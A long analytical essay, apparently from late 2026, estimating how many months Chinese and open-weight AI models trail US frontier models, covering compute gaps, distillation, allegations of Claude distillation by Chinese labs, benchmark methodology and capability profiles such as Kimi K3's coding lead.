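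Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the richer developers probably innovate faster. They can run more experiments, and they pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

An idea that came from a rich company didn't necessarily need a rich company's compute, which weakens that last argument. By Barnett's figures, the Transformer's experiments fit on one machine with eight chips. The bigger problem for followers is that many of them publish their methods. DeepSeek described MLA and GRPO openly, while OpenAI kept o1's training method private.

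### Reproducing a method

Secrets leak anyway, because researchers change jobs and gossip. Competitors also learn from a finished product that something is possible, so they know where to put their effort.

AlphaFold 2 is a well-documented case. Google DeepMind presented the program in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, but gave only an outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold from that outline. The team didn't know the exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind didn't publish until the day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold's predictions matched the true shapes with an average score of 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, which left it about twice as far from a perfect score. Some of that gap may come from compute, since RoseTTAFold used about half as much, but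 Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was also more efficient.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so both developers were further behind its internal work than the dates suggest. R1 may also not be an independent replication, because US agencies now allege that DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of American models.

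Epoch AI doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold compute gap. It cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3%, though it admits that the estimate is not directly comparable. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to experiment, and leaders copy too.

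But a leader and a follower who read each other's work don't benefit equally, because the follower has more to learn. In Gan's model, this can be enough to keep a follower with a tenth of the compute within a few months of the leader. The follower can also avoid the three-month delay when the new method is a post-training method, because it can apply it to a base model it already has. So Epoch AI seems right about whether a follower can match the leader, but too pessimistic about whether it can stay close.

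### How distillation works

Distillation copies what a model has learned without copying how its developer trained it. The follower writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It throws out the bad answers and keeps the good ones, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it. Then it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them by minimizing

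−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gives to that token. The sum is large when the student finds the teacher's answer unlikely.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015. Customers of a closed model normally see only the tokens it outputs, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says today's practice is better called training on synthetic data.

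Developers also use stronger models to clean their training data and to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. This grading is most valuable for work that no automatic test can score, such as converting a large program from one language to another with every feature intact.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen

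The best-known public test dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. By the 6 × N × D rule, one pass through that text takes the largest of these students about 8 × 10^20 operations, or one five-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. (A note in Epoch AI's essay classes this as distillation in the stricter 2015 sense, but DeepSeek trained the students on R1's written output, as any customer could.)

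AIME is a competition mathematics exam, MATH is a larger and mostly easier collection of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
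| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student, with 1.5B parameters, keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. Counting only the points above that, the 1.5B student keeps only 19% of R1's score, the 7B student about half, and the 32B student 80%.

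Science questions require facts, and a small model has less room to store them. Counting only active parameters understates how much smaller the students are, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and even the 32B student has only about a twentieth as many. The MATH scores of the two smallest students slightly overstate what distillation achieved, because DeepSeek started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics.

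Epoch AI compared the students with models that reached similar scores without distillation. The models that matched the students on GPQA had used several times as much pre-training compute, and those that matched them on MATH had used several orders of magnitude more. Because the savings differ so much between benchmarks, no single benchmark can measure the overall value of distillation.

The evidence on broad ability is patchier. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini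 models are noticeably worse at recalling knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

Leaders can get some of that saving too. GPT-5-mini is a leader's distillation of its own model, and a leader can also learn from strong models it hasn't released. But this mostly gives the leader cheaper products. Unlike a follower, it can't use distillation to gain abilities that none of its own models have yet.

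### Why narrow skills are cheaper to copy

A narrow skill uses a limited set of techniques, and a few hundred thousand worked examples can show most of them many times. Broad ability requires many such skills and many facts. Each needs its own examples, and a small student model eventually runs out of capacity.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) used distillation to teach models to operate software, training them on a quarter or half of 200 applications and testing them on all 200. On the applications they were trained on, the models gained 65 to 87% of the improvement that training on all 200 would have brought. On the rest, they gained only 22 to 27%. A developer that cares about a few applications can therefore get most of the benefit by distilling those alone, but one that wants a generally competent model has to cover nearly everything.

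The student must also be capable of learning the skill. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on reasoning from recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from under 1% to between 52 and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers brought it to 3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. The near-zero starting score probably exaggerates the improvement, since it suggests that the untrained model wasn't answering in the expected form. On MATH, the student scored only 12 to 16% with the reasoning, compared with 11% without it. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, half that size, did far better on MATH, but it started from a specialized base model and trained on 800,000 examples.

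Anthropic thinks that distilled skills spread further than this. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model improved in biology and hacking even when the teacher's answers contained little about either subject, but it gives no figures. The two findings may be compatible, since better general reasoning would help a little everywhere while each application still needs its own practice.

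Kimi K3 looks more like a case of narrow transfer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's output. Claude's filters block advanced attacks, so that output would contain few examples of them. This is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put its effort into other skills. CNAS points out the same ambiguity in Chinese models generally, which come closer to American models in programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they chose the most useful ones.

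Narrow skills take fewer resources to copy than broad ability, so copying favours a developer that wants to be strong in one field over one that wants to match the leader everywhere. However, its competitors can learn from the same teacher model.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three concentrated on coding, using software tools, and reasoning over long tasks, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for its reinforcement learning. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude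 distillation*.

The accusations then grew. In April a White House memo accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. In June Anthropic wrote to the Senate that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five.

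| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models, and saved exchanges for training.

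The same month, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). They also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it took, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

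The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The commerce ministry had already said in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that there was no evidence for the charge against K3 and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

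In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports a more specific reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. By Xian's count, K3 came out only 15 days after Fable 5 went public, which would be record time for training a frontier model. This is a good argument that Fable 5 played no part in K3's pre-training, but a much weaker one for post-training. The whole R1 distillation needed only 4 billion tokens, and Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The timing also doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude and GPT models. Shen also quotes AI experts who objected that US officials had offered no evidence.

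Anthropic is in the best position to know who uses Claude, and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. But it competes with the companies it accuses, it cites the campaigns in support of export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

### How much the copying helped

CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February allegations totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is at least 37 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

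Such totals overstate the amount of useful training data. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of one batch of exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. In long programming sessions, each exchange may repeat much of the one before.

Nobody has measured how much distillation improved the accused companies' models. CNAS explains that to measure this, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the data nor the base models, and the runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to this much trouble without a benefit. That is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that these companies depend on it, since a company would also do it to save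 a few months or a modest amount of money.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's output gives a student model a good start in reasoning, but denies that this is the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. American developers use them too. Thinking Machines used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The agencies' phrase "the core" therefore goes further than the public evidence supports. That evidence is consistent with distillation being either a large help or a convenience.

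### Limits of copying

A follower can only learn from models it can reach. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it hasn't released to the public, and a leader that keeps its best model to itself for six months adds six months to the copier's delay. It can also withhold particular skills. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, Anthropic says, but gave up because of the safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Partial measures leak more. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning in place of the original, but in *The Distillation Game* students still learned something from summaries. (A complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies, in the view of Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*.)

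Imitation also doesn't replace practice. To work reliably in many settings, a model generally needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which takes compute and realistic tasks. Where answers are easy to check, practice can beat imitation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B on mathematical reasoning, and the best one trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the distilled one. Another version trained with reinforcement learning did poorly, probably because its practice questions were too easy, so the result depends heavily on how the training is done. The better result suggests that a follower cut off from its teachers could still make progress in mathematics and programming if it had enough chips.

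A student trained only to imitate its teacher can't systematically surpass it, because the training rewards matching the teacher. A follower can go further if it can check the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in 60% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a follower that collects five per problem will have at least one correct solution 99% of the time. A student trained only on the correct solutions might then succeed on its first try more often than the teacher does. The follower could also train the student on each skill using the teacher that is best at it. The student could then have a higher average score than any one teacher, though not the top score in any single skill.

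K3's first place in front-end coding is therefore hard to explain by imitation alone. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's output, it must have added something of its own in that field, such as better selection of examples or further reinforcement learning.

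## Measurements of the overall lag

To estimate how far one developer trails another, testers combine each model's results on many tests into a single score, then find when the leader's models first reached the follower's score. Both steps involve choices, and estimates for the best Chinese and open-weight models in 2026 range from about one month to ten.

### From test scores to months

A plain average of test scores would be misleading, because tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Most evaluators instead use item response theory, which psychologists developed for school exams. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability c and each task a difficulty d. On the scale CAISI uses, the chance that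 the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − c)/400))

CAISI chooses the values of c and d that best fit all the results. An advantage of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works similarly but at the level of whole benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, explains that the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and its slope, or how sharply results improve as models become more capable. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

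Comparing the release dates of models with similar scores gives the lag in months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6. K3 therefore came out 5.3 months after a slightly weaker US model and 4.4 months after a slightly stronger one. scaling01 had reached the same range from a preliminary score.

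The error in the scores adds more uncertainty than the choice between those two dates. The 90% interval for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. At 14 points a year, that margin of 2.5 points equals about two months in either direction.

### Epoch AI's series

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score so far and measured the time since the best US score was last no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest gap, from March 2023 to May 2024, was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

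In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models from all countries lagged the best models by an average of three months (3.5 in its method note, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). This is shorter than the Chinese lag partly because the group included Meta, whose Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in mid-2024, so the open-weight lag was zero for a while.

Epoch AI found that the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. That suggests a small increase since the October analysis, but the method also changed. The October analysis averaged over levels of capability, while the later one averaged over days. Both counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Requiring the open model to score higher outright would raise the 2026 figure to six months, a bigger change than the apparent increase since October.

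### The US government's evaluations

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Epoch AI also scores V4 close to GPT-5, with 149.2 for V4 and 150 for GPT-5, but it gives 151.0 to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4. A US model first beat 151.0 in November 2025, five months before K2.6 was released. Estimates of China's lag that spring therefore differed partly because they treated different models as China's best.

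In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. That is two months shorter than the lag for V4, but the difference is not reliable evidence that China gained ground, because CAISI had changed the tests. V4's score covered five subjects, including abstract reasoning, which the overall score for GLM-5.2 left out. V4 had solved 46% of the abstract reasoning tasks, while GPT-5.5 had solved 79%.

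CAISI's other evaluations don't give an overall lag. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was behind Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering, though Opus 4 was then more than five months old. The joint British and American test of K3 in July 2026 covered only hacking.

CAISI is also not neutral, because it is part of NIST, whose aims include advancing American leadership in AI. Epoch AI's separate scores support CAISI's result, at least for V4.

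### Why the figures disagree

The choice of index can change K3's measured lag by several months. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scaling01 found that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Programming and agent tasks, most of them short, make up 58% of that index. Many customers pay for this kind of work, so the index may be a good guide to everyday usefulness, but it is a weaker guide to general capability.

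When K3 came out, it ranked third on that index, behind Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week old. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. But the ages of those two models don't show how far K3 lagged, because K3 had not reached the level of either one.

Developers also choose which test results to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and that none tested hacking or long documents. DeepSeek's own results likewise made V4 look only two months behind, while CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

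Some of the smallest published gaps are percentages, which don't translate directly into time. Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the best US and Chinese models in March 2026, using preference ratings based on people's choices between two models' answers. If the top rating is around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the usual formula people would prefer the US model 56% of the time. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same 40-point difference would be 8%.

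A 56% preference is compatible with a lag of several months. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini by the same margin, and the two are four points apart on Epoch AI's index. At the current pace, the frontier takes about three and a half months to rise four points.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated that the performance gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). If the underlying scores have a maximum, the gap could have narrowed because scores converge near that ceiling, as described earlier, while the lag in months stayed the same.

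### Public and private tests

Developers can tune a model to a test they know by training it on similar problems or adjusting it until its score improves. Test questions also get into training data by accident. Both are less likely with private tests, so a model that does much better on public tests than on private ones is probably less capable than its public scores suggest.

A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, measured how far open models lagged closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, mostly at every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open one to pass each. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

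Both ranges may overstate how far behind the best open model is. The method measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. A new open model often crosses several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. For example, Kimi K2.5 crossed a threshold that a closed model had crossed ten months earlier, even though it was less than ten months behind overall. This possible overstatement doesn't explain the difference between public and private tests, because the method was the same for both.

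Some of the private tests may also favor closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Private tests of open models often run on outside companies' servers, where faulty setups can lower the scores. The real difference between public and private tests is therefore probably smaller than the twofold difference in the forum analysis.

CAISI's two programming tests allow a closer comparison. SWE-Bench Verified is public and tests whether models can fix bugs in well-known software. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether they can rewrite a program in another language.

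| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |

In terms of odds, GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 is 1.5-fold on the public test and 4.5-fold on the private one, while Opus 4.8's advantage over GLM-5.2 is about 2.2-fold on both. The second comparison weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. Either Anthropic's model benefits from familiarity with the public test as much as Z.ai's does, or GPT-5.5 is very good at rewriting programs. Two tests are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

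Critics of CAISI object that outsiders can't check results from tests it doesn't publish. CAISI replies that it chose its tests in advance and did not select them by their results. To check that it was running V4 properly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them, which would invalidate the tests.

The critics are right that nobody outside CAISI can confirm how it chose the tests or see what is in PortBench. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so if any questions leaked, US developers were more likely to benefit. But PortBench was the only private test among the 15 behind GLM-5.2's overall score, and the model was still six months behind. The private tests may affect the size of the lag, but they can't account for most of it.

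### Growing, shrinking or stable

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the starting date and on whether it is measured in months or points. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for eight models that were each China's best when they came out. For each model, it shows how many months before its release a US model had first scored higher, and how many points ahead the best US model was on the release date.

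| Chinese model | Release | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

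Measured in months, the lag fell sharply from 2024 to R1, grew during 2025 and then shrank slightly. In the forum analysis, the gap was also smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards, but the data end before K3. Each of these lags could be off by about two months, so the decline since November 2025 may be noise. A stable lag of around five months would fit the 2026 figures about as well. These lags are also measured on release day, when they are smallest, and they grow until the next Chinese release.

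The gap in points more than doubled between mid-2025 and May 2026, although the lag in months hardly changed from January on. According to Epoch AI, progress on the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, so each month of lag now covers more capability. DeepSeek-V2 was nearly 14 months behind the frontier but only three points short of it, while K3 was five points short at less than five months behind. Zvi Mowshowitz also writes in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", and guesses that K3 trails by about six months.

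The newest figures, from autumn 2026, are harder to interpret. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage has the problems described above. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. This warning is about the future, so it doesn't conflict with the small gap measured in October.

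### Models that leaders haven't released

All of these measurements compare models that outsiders can test, and leading developers sometimes hold back stronger ones. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026. The company gave a limited group access in April, but the public did not get a model of similar strength, Fable 5, until June. scaling01 used Anthropic's own scores for Mythos Preview to estimate that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index.

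If the February version was already that good, the best Chinese model at the time, K2.5, was 13 points behind the best US model in existence but only eight points behind the best one Epoch AI had scored. The five-point difference equals about four months of progress at the current pace.

Counting Mythos Preview changes K3's lag much less. Anthropic would have passed K3's level on 24 February, nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag would be 4.7 months instead of 4.4. K3's lag depends on when US developers first reached its level, so even a far stronger hidden model changes the lag only if it came before the first released model at that level. A stronger hidden model mainly increases how far the follower still has to go. Extrapolating from Moonshot's past progress, scaling01 estimated that the company would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the model's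 limited release.

Chinese developers also take time to release a finished model, so only the difference between their delay and that of US companies matters. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at US companies could add about a month to the lag. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and if a leading developer kept its best models for internal use, lags measured from public releases would be much less informative.

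### Compared with the compute gap

The delay calculation described earlier implies that a tenfold compute gap alone would put a follower about 20 months behind, or 11 months if both sides share progress in algorithms. Most lags measured in 2026 are shorter, between four and eight months. DeepSeek has about a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute. The same calculation would put it almost 20 months behind even with shared progress, but CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

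Individual training runs show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and speculates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, shared improvements over that period would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. Unless the GPT-5 estimate is far too high, most of the remaining factor of seven must have come from elsewhere, such as distillation, copied methods or Moonshot's own efficiency. Gan's model gives a five-month lag for a tenfold compute gap if spillovers close 10% of the capability gap each month. That matches the measurements, but the match alone can't show that spillovers cause the lag.

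The lag also follows compute only loosely across individual companies. By early August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only US companies with models that scored higher than K3 on Epoch AI's list. K3 scored higher than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, although Google DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

At the other extreme, Mistral's Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored 142.5, just below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. This 16-month lag is within the range expected from a tenfold compute gap alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Medium 3.5 was not meant to be Mistral's largest model. But Mistral can read the same papers and download the same open-weight models as Moonshot, so access to other developers' work doesn't by itself keep a company close to the frontier.

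## Comparisons of strengths and weaknesses by capability

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but less than half as high on hacking puzzles. Its overall lag of eight months is an average over very uneven results. For a developer with little compute, it matters whether a relative strength like the one in mathematics lasts, and whether the developer can choose where to have one.

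### Which strengths last

The longest record comes from Arena, a website where people give the same request to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Raman and colleagues compared their model of competition with Arena's ratings of 422 AI models from 59 organizations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They used the eight categories with continuous data: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, long queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

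Raw ratings mainly reflect which developer is best overall. To isolate each developer's profile, Raman and colleagues took its highest-rated model at each date and fitted

rating = constant + developer effect + category effect + residual

The residual measures how much better or worse a developer does in a category than its overall level predicts. Suppose developer A has ratings of 1,400 in coding and 1,360 in writing, and developer B has 1,320 in both. Coding ratings average 20 points higher than writing ratings, so B's overall level predicts 1,330 in coding and 1,310 in writing. B's residual in writing is therefore +10, even though it trails A by 40 points in that category. B has a relative strength in writing but not a targeted lead, which requires first place.

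In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the residual had the same sign in all eleven quarters. The quarters aren't independent, because a model can remain its developer's best for several of them. But even if the data amounted to only five independent periods, chance would produce only six or seven such pairs, and with eleven it would be unlikely to produce even one. Some developers therefore have lasting strengths and weaknesses relative to their overall level. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall level predicted, and Anthropic was consistently worse than predicted in the English category.

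These profiles don't correspond closely to compute. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic did relatively well on long queries and instruction following. Across all pairs of developers, profiles were about as similar as they would be if randomly reshuffled. The differences between strong and weak categories grew at first and then shrank.

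Most weaknesses are temporary. Raman and colleagues examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For every 10 points further the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one gained an extra 4.8 points there. In 2026, the extra gain was 8.5 points. Random rating errors could produce a similar pattern, because an old model rated too low by chance would make its successor's gain look larger. The researchers corrected for this, and a separate test on 116,257 votes suggested that such errors would account for only about one point in ten.

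This result is compatible with the 29 lasting strengths and weaknesses because the regression gives each developer its own average rate of improvement in each category. It mostly measures how quickly developers return to their usual profiles. These developers replaced their top models every two to three months on average, and a rival would close about half of an unusual gap with one release and all but 14% of it after three. So a targeted lead that depends on a leader's temporary weakness should last months rather than years, unless the smaller developer keeps improving.

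A leader that has been overtaken in a category may improve there without reacting to the smaller developer. When Raman and colleagues separated the gap into a developer's own past weakness and its rival's strength, only the developer's weakness predicted its improvement. So the data don't show that developers respond to being overtaken. A developer could be repairing its weakest categories, or its next model could be closer to its usual profile by chance.

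Arena's ratings have also become more crowded. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models fell by 53%, averaged over the categories, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. In a crowded field, a small improvement is enough for one developer to take first place from another.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's front-end coding board in July 2026 with a rating of 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. By the usual formula for converting ratings to win rates, voters would prefer K3 to Fable 5 in 57% of comparisons and to GPT-5.6 Sol in 59%. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. On Arena's overall board, K3 only entered the top ten that week, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜*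 (2026).

On hacking tests, by contrast, K3 scored far below the leading US models. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and earns credit for each stage of a working attack that it completes. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found that K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76%, The Decoder reports. Those models reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 never reached it.

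Measured in months, however, K3 was about as far behind in hacking as it was overall. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5, which dates from April, and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are much closer to K3's 32% than to the 76% of the newest US models. (The two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in the first and 24% in the second.) K3 also beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. These comparisons put K3 roughly three to five months behind.

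The gap in points is so large because US models improved very quickly at hacking that spring. GLM-5.2 shows the same effect, since it was four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, which makes hacking one of its better areas when measured in time. K3's lead in front-end coding is harder to explain than its low score in hacking.

### Focus

The simplest explanation for the lead is that Moonshot worked hard on its models' ability to build websites. It sells a website builder, so better web design improves one of its products. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists coding, 3D modeling and financial research, but not hacking, as the major advances in K3's successor.

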